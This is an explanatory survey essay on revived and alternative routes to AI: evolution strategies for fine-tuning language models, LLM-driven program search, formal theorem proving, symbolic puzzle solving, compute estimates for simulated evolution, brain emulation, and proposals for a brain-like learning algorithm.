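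Sarkar's group used ES to train a small recurrent language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 copies. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, better than the 3.58 of a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation on equal batches of data. But the largest population took around 180 times as many GPU-hours, and very small populations did much worse. The comparison also somewhat favors ES, because the transformer used plain gradient descent instead of the better optimizers that language models normally get. So the same algorithm that works with about 30 copies when it starts from a pretrained model needs an enormous amount of compute when it starts from scratch.

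### Making large populations cheap

Even with a pretrained model, plain ES runs inefficiently on GPUs because each copy's separate weights must be fetched from memory, which brings back the von Neumann bottleneck. Sarkar and colleagues solved this by restricting the noise. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full noise requires 16.8 million random numbers per copy. Their method, EGGROLL, draws two columns of 4,096 random numbers, a and b, and uses a·bᵀ as the noise, so it needs only 8,192.

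If M is the shared weight table and u is the input, a copy's output is

u · (M + σ·a·bᵀ)ᵀ = u·Mᵀ + σ·(u·b)·aᵀ

The computationally heavy product, u·Mᵀ, now uses the same table for every copy, so the GPU can process all the copies in one ordinary matrix multiplication. The correction for each copy takes very little computation. Because the update sums the noise from many copies, it can still change the whole table freely. Training became about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations, and reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

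With this method, RWKV-7, a modern recurrent network with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. The network's fixed-size state leaves more memory for copies. One GPU could generate 1,024 answers at a time with ES and only 64 with GRPO. On Qwen transformers, EGGROLL only matched GRPO, so some of its advantage seems to come from the recurrent model. Sarkar's group also trained a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model, a size at which GRPO would not fit in memory. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, the model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics exam, had risen from 7% to 33%.

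### Replications

Qiu's headline result has not held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same ES code on two small models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points. Both groups tested the two models on Countdown, with these accuracies in per cent (for Qiu's group, the better of two GRPO settings):

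| Model and method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ES | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 14.5 | 37.6 |

ES did about as well as before on one model and better on the other. GRPO improved more, scoring roughly four times as high as before on Qwen and two and a half times as high on Llama. Abdi's group suggests that the GRPO software, its settings or the way of measuring accuracy may account for the difference. The most likely explanation is that the original comparison used a weak version of reinforcement learning, despite the tuning. ES works on models of this size, but the claim that it clearly beats reinforcement learning looks doubtful.

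Abdi's group also found that ES damaged other abilities. As training on Countdown continued, the Qwen model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell about 10% from its best value. Its Countdown score had stopped improving after about 200 rounds. Under GRPO, HellaSwag scores stayed level. After 500 rounds, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO.

Ba and colleagues dispute the conclusion. In their experiments, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet performance on tasks outside the training set mostly held steady. Undoing the smaller weight changes, which made up most of the total number, had little effect on the trained task. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, since Abdi's group trained on only 200 examples and tested forgetting with one model and one benchmark. Both findings could be correct, in which case ES training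 should use more data and stop sooner.

Researchers also disagree about the right population size. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces some failures of small populations to the z-scores. With two copies, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, no matter how much better one copy did. Switching off z-score normalisation rescued two-copy training runs that otherwise collapsed, but Ba's group found normalisation essential in its own tests. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct ES "ineffective and unstable" for large language models and argues for confining the search to a few promising directions. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the runs Qiu's laboratory has since reported on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

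### One good answer or many different ones

Those larger runs appear in the August 2026 study by Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*. They trained nine Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 32 copies and 500 rounds, and measured "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

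pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) / (ways to choose k of all n answers)

This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, but with a large k it measures how many problems the model can solve at all, which matters when a program can check the answers.

Models trained with reinforcement learning generally did better when given one attempt per problem. In the tests on school mathematics, models trained with evolution strategies (ES) typically matched them at two attempts and did better with more. With enough attempts, some of the original models, without either kind of training, also overtook their reinforcement-learning versions, but none overtook the ES versions. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning concentrates on answers that already score well, which makes less common correct answers even rarer. ES favors weights that still perform well after random changes.

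For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Hayes's group counted the problems on three benchmarks that the original model failed but each method's version solved, and those that the original solved but the new version failed. ES gained 84 problems and lost 24, while reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. ES's advantage was smaller in the largest model, where it was clearly ahead on only one of the three benchmarks. For the larger models, the group compared its own ES runs with reinforcement-learning models that other teams had published, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

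Ba's group, working separately, gave GRPO and ES the same number of FLOP and found a similar pattern. Averaged over six tasks, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 47.1% on a single attempt with GRPO and 45.9% with ES. With 32 attempts, it scored 77.0% with GRPO and 80.4% with ES. The untrained model scored 44.1% on a single attempt and 78.6% with 32, so GRPO lowered its 32-attempt score. Other differences were small. On a harder mathematics test, ES led by 0.9 points at 32 attempts, about what one extra correct answer on a single 30-question exam adds to the average. ES also slightly lowered the single-attempt average of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 60.1% before training to 59.6%.

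ES has therefore returned as a way to fine-tune models. It is an unusually clear example of a revival because the algorithm barely changed. The evidence so far covers only models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading models.

### Evolving programs

Genetic programming evolves computer programs by making random edits to a population of them, testing the results and keeping the best. John Koza developed the method from the late 1980s. It solved some small design problems but scaled badly because most random edits break working code.

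A language model trained on a lot of code can propose plausible edits to programs. The system puts a few of the best programs so far into a prompt and asks the model for a better one. It then runs the new program, scores it automatically and adds it to the population if it does well. Qiu and colleagues describe this approach as using the language model as an evolutionary operator. It can work even if most of the model's proposals are wrong, because the automatic scoring filters them out.

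Google DeepMind's FunSearch was the first prominent success, in 2023. One of its problems was to find the largest possible cap set, a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each of n dimensions. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set previously known had 496. FunSearch evolved a short program that builds one with 512. It needed around a million samples from its language model and evolved only a single function.

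AlphaEvolve, which the same company announced in May 2025, uses stronger models, can edit whole files and needs only thousands of samples. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The saving increases for larger matrices because programs can apply the new method repeatedly to blocks of them. The work then grows as the 2.793rd power of the matrix's width instead of the 2.807th. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its later system, ShinkaEvolve, set a record for packing 26 circles into a square after only about 150 samples.

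Evolutionary selection adds something beyond asking the language model repeatedly. The AlphaEvolve paper reports that results got worse when the model was always given the original program instead of the best ones found so far. But nobody got comparable results from selection when the edits were random, and the number of samples fell steeply at a time when language models were improving quickly.

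### Searching for proofs

Automated theorem proving is one of the oldest projects in symbolic AI. A program starts from a statement and tries permitted steps until it reaches a complete proof. This is difficult because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With 50 plausible steps at each point, there are about 10^17 sequences of ten steps. If a guide can reliably narrow each choice to three, only about 59,000 remain.

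Experts used to write the rules that guide a proof search by hand. A neural network can now learn this guidance from existing proofs, and it can also learn which unfinished proofs look promising. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, then checks every step. Because Lean accepts only valid steps, the network's bad guesses waste time but cannot produce a false proof of the statement as written. The results of these checks also serve as rewards, so the network can train on problems that no person has solved in writing.

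In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a formal proof language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 the start-up Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle, which also writes its proofs in Lean, had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. In January 2026 Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together produced a Lean proof that settled a fairly obscure problem, number 728 on a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

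Symbolic approaches have produced results in mathematical proof since 2020, when Hooker wrote that they had "yet to bear fruit". The new systems developed from the old provers and still have their essential feature, which is that every step follows an explicit rule that a simple program can check.

The symbolic part isn't always necessary, however. At the 2025 Olympiad, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five of the six problems, writing their proofs in ordinary prose for people to mark. Hayes and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that has since disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry after searching through many candidate proofs. A formal checker is most useful when there are more candidates than people can read, or when a proof is so long that a reader might miss a mistake.

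### AlexNot and the case for symbols

The hybrids don't show how far a symbolic program could get on its own with current computers. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tested this with AlexNot, a program that contains no neural network. The test used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show two to six pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance.

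AlexNot uses evolutionary search to find a short program that reproduces the examples. It penalises both errors and complexity, on the principle that a rule which compresses the examples well has probably captured what they have in common. Hand-written pattern detectors for notions such as movement, counting and sameness guide the search, as a language model does in AlphaEvolve.

It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the three best entries in the 2025 ARC contest, which had similar scores at over 5,000 times the cost. The comparison slightly favors it, because those entries were tested on hidden puzzles, while the public ones are open to anyone. The best frontier models now score above 90%.

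Such a low cost would matter more if extra computing time could raise AlexNot's score substantially. The computation needed for program search usually grows very quickly as rules get longer. If each additional step in a rule offers 50 choices, an unguided search needs 50 times the computation to find a rule one step longer, so even 5,000 times the computation would add only about two steps. Better pattern detectors would improve on that, but people would have to write them.

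AlexNot therefore hasn't made symbolic AI competitive again on accuracy, although it might be useful where cost or a readable explanation matters most. Its answers are programs that a person can inspect. Case and Danger write that they "do not think our field should return to pure-symbolic AI". Claude, a language model, helped them with the code and research. They also combined AlexNot with the neural system that won the 2025 contest and got 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they present as evidence that the two approaches work better together than apart.

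The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued for such combinations, known as neurosymbolic AI, and sees recent events as proof that he was right. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, he points to LeCun's decision to join a company that appears to combine neural networks with explicit reasoning, much as Marcus proposed in 2020. This is weak evidence because, as one reader replied, people may be leaving language models more because those models disappointed them than because the alternative has merit. A better argument for Marcus is that AlphaProof and Aristotle are hybrids, and that their checkers provide a guarantee no neural network has been able to give.

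Another reading is that symbolic methods have survived as tools for deep learning. Removing each component in turn favours this view for now. Without a learned guide, proof search and program evolution become impractical again for hard problems, and the score on ARC puzzles is 13%. Language models still solved five Olympiad problems without Lean. But this comparison depends on the task. Removing AlphaEvolve's automatic test would leave no way to tell a record from a mistake, and a mathematician would find it very hard to check a thousand machine-written proofs without Lean.

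A system that combines neural and symbolic parts, with neither merely an accessory, would need to be trained as a whole. Backpropagation requires measuring how the error responds to a slight change at every stage, and a logical rule or a database lookup usually doesn't provide that information. Sarkar and colleagues suggest using evolution strategies instead, because they need only a final score. This is still a proposal, but it would let evolution strategies train systems that backpropagation cannot.

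## Simulated evolution, brain emulation and brain-like algorithms

The methods that have been revived so far each do a limited job, such as recognising objects or searching for proofs. Some older proposals aim directly at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn almost any intellectual task a person can. These proposals are to rerun evolution inside a computer, to copy a brain neuron by neuron, or to work out the brain's learning method and program it. Each imitates something that has already produced intelligence, so it is hard to call any of them impossible. But simulated evolution needs far more compute than anyone has, copying a brain needs measurements nobody can yet make, and a brain-like program needs an idea nobody has had.

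### Repeating evolution

The best-known estimate of the compute needed to simulate evolution comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. One of her reference points was all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution, which she put at about 10^41 FLOP. That is 200 trillion times the training compute of Grok 4.

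The total depends heavily on the brain size of the average animal. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, notes that Cotra assumed a brain about the size of a nematode worm's. A billion years, a generous round figure for the age of nervous systems, is about 3×10^16 seconds, so 10^41 FLOP comes to about 3×10^24 FLOP a second for all the animals alive at once. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. If each neuron needs some 30 FLOP a second, a worm needs about 10^4, and that rate is enough for 3×10^20 worms. But a detailed biological model of a neuron takes about 1.2 million FLOP a second, which raises the total for the same number of worms to about 4×10^45 FLOP. Neither total includes the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment.

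Kokotajlo, a philosopher who works on AI forecasting, thinks engineers could evolve intelligence with much less compute than it would take to replay natural evolution. They could start with large-brained land animals, which he guesses would save one or two orders of magnitude. They could remove natural limits on brain size, such as the brain's energy use and the width of the birth canal, and let animals pass on part of what they have learned. They could raise the mutation rate, stop wasteful competition, such as for bigger antlers, and intervene when a species stops improving. They could also select directly for intelligence, for example by scattering machines that dispense food when an animal solves a puzzle. He points out that dog breeders changed wolves far faster than natural selection had.

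Only the first of these savings has a numerical estimate. To reduce the compute required to 10^35 FLOP, the amount Kokotajlo had in mind, the others would together have to cut it by at least another four orders of magnitude. Dog breeding is some evidence that selection can work quickly, but breeders relied largely on variation that wolves already had, whereas a simulation would have to produce abilities that none of its creatures started with.

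Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a deeper problem in their 2012 paper *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* If intelligent life evolved on only one suitable planet in a million, the people on that planet would still look back on a history in which evolution succeeded, because the other planets would have nobody to look back. The 10^41 FLOP might therefore be the compute needed for one extremely lucky run. At those odds, engineers would expect to need a million such runs, or 10^47 FLOP.

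This problem applies much less to clever animals outside the human line. Octopuses and crows evolved their problem-solving abilities independently of our ancestors, and people would exist whether or not octopuses were clever. These abilities are therefore better evidence than human intelligence that evolution can produce a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the step from clever animals to people, which seems to have happened only once.

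The remaining doubt depends partly on what people can infer from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Under the "self-indication assumption", people should favour theories on which more observers exist, and so theories on which intelligence evolves easily. Under the rival "self-sampling assumption", people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all actual observers, which makes the evolution of intelligence on Earth weak evidence that it evolves easily. Starting the simulation with a crow would reduce the luck needed, but someone would first have to program a working crow brain.

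### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo's estimate of 10^35 FLOP comes from a thought experiment. He asked what people could have built with the methods of 2020 if their computers had been 10^12 times faster, with memory to match. The largest projects of the time used about 10^23 FLOP, so they would have had 10^35. He described five programmes:

- OmegaStar enlarges AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, about ten million times, to the size of a human brain. It then trains on some 30,000 other games and on predicting text and video.
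- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10^17 parameters, about 36,000 times as many as Kimi K3. Copies of it split up tasks, call one another and use tools, while an evolutionary search keeps the best arrangements for 50,000 generations.
- Crystal Nights is simulated evolution with the shortcuts described above.
- Skunkworks runs engineering simulations with a million times more computation each, and tests a thousand variants of every design for a thousand generations.
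- Neuromorph starts from a scan of a human brain, fills in what the scan missed with biologically plausible guesses, runs the result for a simulated year and adjusts it. The budget allows ten billion such runs.

Cotra's median estimate was roughly 10^35 FLOP, which implies about a 50% chance that this much compute would have been enough for transformative AI with 2020 methods. Kokotajlo could not think of a plausible way for all five programmes to fail, so his reasoning led him to 99%, but he answered 90% out of caution. After hearing objections, he lowered this to 80%, partly because scaling laws might stop holding.

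The five programmes are not independent, because OmegaStar and Amp both rely on neural networks continuing to improve as they grow, and most of the others rely on blind search finding something useful. If each has an even chance of success, the chance that all five fail is therefore higher than the roughly 3% it would be if they were independent.

A reader's review, posted below Kokotajlo's essay, made a more basic objection. The reviewer liked the question but thought the examples described only each project's inputs and left readers to assume that such large numbers must produce something remarkable. The reviewer calculated that GPT-3's budget could already have paid for a smaller Amp, with about 1,600 arrangements, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls to the model in each trial. Nobody could say whether 1,600 generations was too few or 50,000 was enough, because nobody knew what either would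 produce. Kokotajlo replied that he had left out the arguments for lack of space and because he was wary of publishing designs for AGI. He would have welcomed reasons why a particular programme would fail.

The objection is right about the examples, and it also applies to 10^41. That figure is the compute of a process that once produced intelligence, but a different process with the same compute might produce nothing. The thought experiment also relaxes only the constraint on compute. GPT-7 would train on 10^17 pieces of data, about 17,000 times the 6 trillion tokens that Merrill and colleagues used for their hybrid.

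Training Grok 4 took about 5,000 times the 10^23 FLOP from which Kokotajlo started, so his budget is still 200 million times larger. Yet parts of two programmes, Amp and Skunkworks, already exist. Language models now write code, call tools and hand parts of a task to copies of themselves, much as in Amp, and AlphaEvolve adds evolutionary selection. It also does some of what Skunkworks was meant to do, for designs that a computer can score. With its stronger language models, AlphaEvolve needed far fewer samples than FunSearch, which suggests that a version of Amp built on GPT-3 would have failed for lack of good proposals, however many generations it ran.

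The other three have advanced less. Companies have focused much of their reinforcement learning work on language models, and nobody has built a brain-sized game player like OmegaStar. There has been little progress towards Crystal Nights. Evolution strategies now fine-tune language models, but they don't simulate creatures or a world. Recent models of whole insect brains are distantly related to Neuromorph.

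### How much compute a brain needs

Any intelligent system the search produced would be enough for Neuromorph, whereas brain emulation aims at a faithful copy of a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation in this sense. If a user asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it does not.

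The amount of computation depends on how closely the model follows each neuron. One of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, uses a single equation for the voltage V across the cell's membrane:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I

The incoming current I raises the voltage V, which otherwise leaks back towards its resting value, V_rest. R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets the speed of the leak. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Simulating the neuron this way takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also follows the opening and closing of the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond.

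Kokotajlo uses a figure of 1.2 million FLOP a second for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, or 1,200 per millisecond. For the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, this gives

1.2×10⁶ × 8.6×10¹⁰ ≈ 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

About 260 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could run the model in real time. Simulating a year would take about 3×10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4.

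But this calculation counts only neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that synapses, the connections between neurons, often account for most of the computation. If each neuron has 3,000 to 6,000 synapses, a human brain has roughly 3×10^14 to 5×10^14. Programs of this kind typically update every synapse 10,000 times a second, for a total of 3×10^18 to 5×10^18 updates a second. At a few operations per update, that is around 10^19 FLOP a second. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives could cut the total by a couple of orders of magnitude, but most current software cannot do this.

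All these figures assume that the chosen level of detail is enough. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOP per second, a wide range because nobody knew which biological details matter. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still could not narrow it. Their hardware estimates leave out glial cells, the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions, and the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. A brain emulated on a machine built to those estimates could not form new memories, so it would be a poor candidate for AGI.

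### What one chip can hold

Zanichelli and colleagues find that, at the level of detail they consider, the whole brain of a worm or a fruit fly fits on one modern GPU. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, which would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory at 15 to 30 kilobytes each, while Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 FLOP a second, which a single chip can manage. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons 2026) gives a figure 50 to 100 times higher, although Schons also led the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Both identify memory and data movement as the main hardware limits.

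This is the same memory wall that slows language models. Zanichelli and colleagues cite measurements in which, every two years, peak arithmetic speed tripled while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates come to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. The memory wall slows brain models more than most programs because their neurons must constantly exchange signals with others on distant chips.

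In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model of the human brain with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. According to Schons, it ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, mostly because the chips were waiting for one another. The group had enough compute for a model of this size but no human wiring diagram, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, at a resolution far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

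### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is the clearest evidence that compute is no longer the main obstacle. In the discussion of Neuromorph, one critic calculated that applying the method to the worm, with 100 brains each run for a simulated day in each of 100 generations, would take about 3×10^17 FLOP. That much compute then cost around $3 and would take 13 minutes on one H100. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, so if compute and wiring were enough, somebody would have emulated the worm long ago. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be unusually hard, because their genes seem to specify each neuron individually, and that Neuromorph needed only to produce something that works.

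Schons blames the lack of recordings. A wiring diagram comes from a dead brain, which technicians slice thinly and photograph with an electron microscope. It shows which neurons touch and in how many places, but not how strongly a signal passes between them or how easily each neuron fires. To set those values, researchers need recordings from a living brain, and even in the worm they have recorded only about half the neurons at once. They record fewer than a third when the worm crawls freely, because its head swings nearly twice its own width each second.

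In 2024, a Berkeley group led by Kristin Scott, with Philip Shiu as first author, published a model of the adult fruit fly's whole brain, built without those recordings. It is based on a map with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains which parts of the model the group measured and which they assumed. The connections and the number of synapses between any two cells come from the map. A program predicted from the images behind the map which chemical each synapse releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. The group gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and membrane resistance.

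When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through several steps to MN9, a neuron that makes a fly extend its proboscis to feed. The model also predicted which neurons along the way should trigger the same movement without any sugar. When the group activated those neurons with light in living flies, some of the predictions held and others failed. This is an impressive result for a model based on wiring and crude guesses, but feeding is a short reflex with a known start and end. Schons adds that the modellers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere.

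In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself, turns towards a smell and eats, and described it as an uploaded brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the published code is for the 2024 brain model, and that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the model to a simulated body. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring and how much from the way the engineers connected the model to the body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Shiu, who co-wrote the brain emulation report, holds shares in the company.

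A mouse's brain would be much harder to record than a fly's. Researchers usually record large numbers of neurons by giving them a protein that glows when they are active. In a mouse, this method can measure about a million cells some 20 times a second, for a total of 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that recording the whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second, about 700 times as many, and that a human brain would take 17 trillion. The light also cannot reach deep tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings from mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

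They propose a way around this. Researchers would record neural activity and map the wiring in the same small animals, learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and apply what they learn to mammals, for which they would have only the structure. One experiment on mouse brain tissue found that a synapse's size predicts its strength, which supports the idea. A related project has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and is mapping the same fish's brain. In a benchmark based on those recordings, a program must predict thirty seconds of activity from the preceding ten. Schons still calls the general approach speculative and notes that few people work on it.

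### What brain emulation would cost

The cost of wiring diagrams has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 per neuron for recent projects in small animals. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google and the Janelia research campus made with partners.

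In a 2023 study, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that having people check the traced neurons would cost $7–21 billion. Google has since developed PATHFINDER, a program that its makers say speeds up the checking 84-fold, which would cut the cost of checking to about $80–250 million. Schons now thinks a full map is possible for about $100 million. These savings are still a forecast, because PATHFINDER's result comes from a preprint and one set of unusually good images.

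His other estimates, for animals of three sizes, are these:

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| GPUs for a simple model | 1 | about 20 | about 20,000 |
| Wiring diagram | hundreds of thousands of dollars for each new one | low hundreds of millions for the first | about $100 billion for the first |
| Convincing emulation | about $100 million | about $1 billion | tens of billions of dollars |

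In the human column, the wiring diagram alone costs more at today's prices than the finished emulation, so Schons must be assuming that mapping will become much cheaper before anyone attempts a human brain. He expects the first emulation of a small animal in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human in the late 2040s, but allows for costs ten times higher and a further 20 to 50 years for the human. He argues that faster AI would not help everywhere, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

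More money and staff could speed up work on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. Brain emulation is better placed than simulated evolution because its supporters can name the measurements they need and begin with an animal that costs little to study. But measurements won't be enough if the missing biological details matter, and nobody will know whether they do until a small emulation works.

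### An undiscovered learning algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects AGI to come from a program that learns as the brain does, without copying anyone's neurons. He believes intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not found. Language models, in his view, make up for lacking it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. Byrnes, who studies the brain as part of his work on AI safety, also wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the essay that attributes little of the progress in language models to better learning algorithms.

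Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The design has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet humans later used the same design to learn farming, mathematics and rocket engineering, which evolution could not have prepared it for. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but no simulation based on them does anything useful. Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm exists that nobody has written down.

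He then makes two stronger claims. The first is that such a program would need very little compute. He guesses that it could train from scratch on something like one gaming GPU, with less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth is 2×10^22, which ten H100s could supply in about two months. Spread over twenty years of human life, 2×10^22 FLOP is about 3×10^13 FLOP a second, about a 3,000th of the 10^17 calculated above for a brain's neurons. Both figures can be right, because an emulation must reproduce the cells' electrical behaviour, while a program only has to perform the calculation that behaviour carries out.

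His second claim is that once the new method does anything impressive, it will be close to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He estimates that closing the remaining gap would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work, over two years or less. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, whereas a brain-like learner would have to learn from scratch. He compares such a learner to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more.

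Byrnes has weaker evidence for his stronger claims. Humans show that some learning method produces general intelligence, but it is less certain that the method is simple. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. That is far less than the weights of a large language model, but far more than the few pages of code that define a transformer. His compute estimate depends on his opinions about what the brain calculates, which he defends elsewhere. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years has the least support, because nobody can measure how much work separates two points on a research path that has not been found.

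### Objections and replies

Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare, but says they happen, so such a method could be valuable and still undiscovered. Nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time, and statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl found a simple way to treat it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, may also turn out to be short, even though it would earn its discoverer a million dollars. These examples show that simple ideas can remain undiscovered, but they don't help anyone estimate how many there are now.

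Others think language models will reach superintelligence before any rival is ready. Byrnes replies that they never will, though he says he may be wrong and does not argue for it in this essay. His test of AGI is whether AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. A related objection is that language models will find the missing algorithm. He expects them to be useful research tools, in the same class as earlier software, but not independent researchers. If he underestimates them, the search for that algorithm could speed up as language models improve, even though they use a different method.

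Some critics also doubt that a hidden algorithm separates language models from people. Transformers and modern recurrent networks work quite differently, but reach similar losses when they train on similar text. This suggests that data and scale matter more than design. But all these networks learn by backpropagation and mostly by predicting text, so they could share a weakness that a brain does not have.

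In the most detailed reply to Byrnes's essay, a commenter accepts that a new method may exist but disputes how suddenly it would arrive. The commenter expects people to find an inefficient version first, perhaps one that needs a thousand times as much compute as a brain, and to run it in a large data centre. They would probably combine it with language models and let it imitate human text, so it would become useful while still well below human level. It would run on a gaming GPU only after more research. The commenter also notes that a guide of about 30 pages could convey the core of today's language models, even though they took many years to develop.

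The two sides also read the history of game-playing programs differently. Computers took many years to go from weak to superhuman play in chess and Go. For Go, the commenter estimates that ten times the compute improved AlphaZero's play by about two to four standard deviations, measured across human players. Going from a skilled amateur to well beyond the best human would then take 30 to 300 times the compute. That increase is modest if plenty of chips are available, but large enough for other people to notice.

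The revivals described earlier fit the commenter's view better than Byrnes's. Recurrent layers came back inside transformers, and evolutionary program search came back with a language model proposing the edits. In both cases, people combined the old method with the leading one as soon as the old one offered some advantage. Byrnes could answer that his method would have no advantage until it was nearly finished. He also expects that once researchers understand the general principle, they could get the remaining details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

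### The companies looking beyond language models

A few prominent researchers have left large AI companies to look for alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes three directions: world models, reinforcement learning from experience, and neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. The researchers agree that people learn from much less experience than current AI does. A learner in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, or about 6.7 million hours at 30 miles an hour, plus billions of miles in simulation. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since a learner driver already has sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving.

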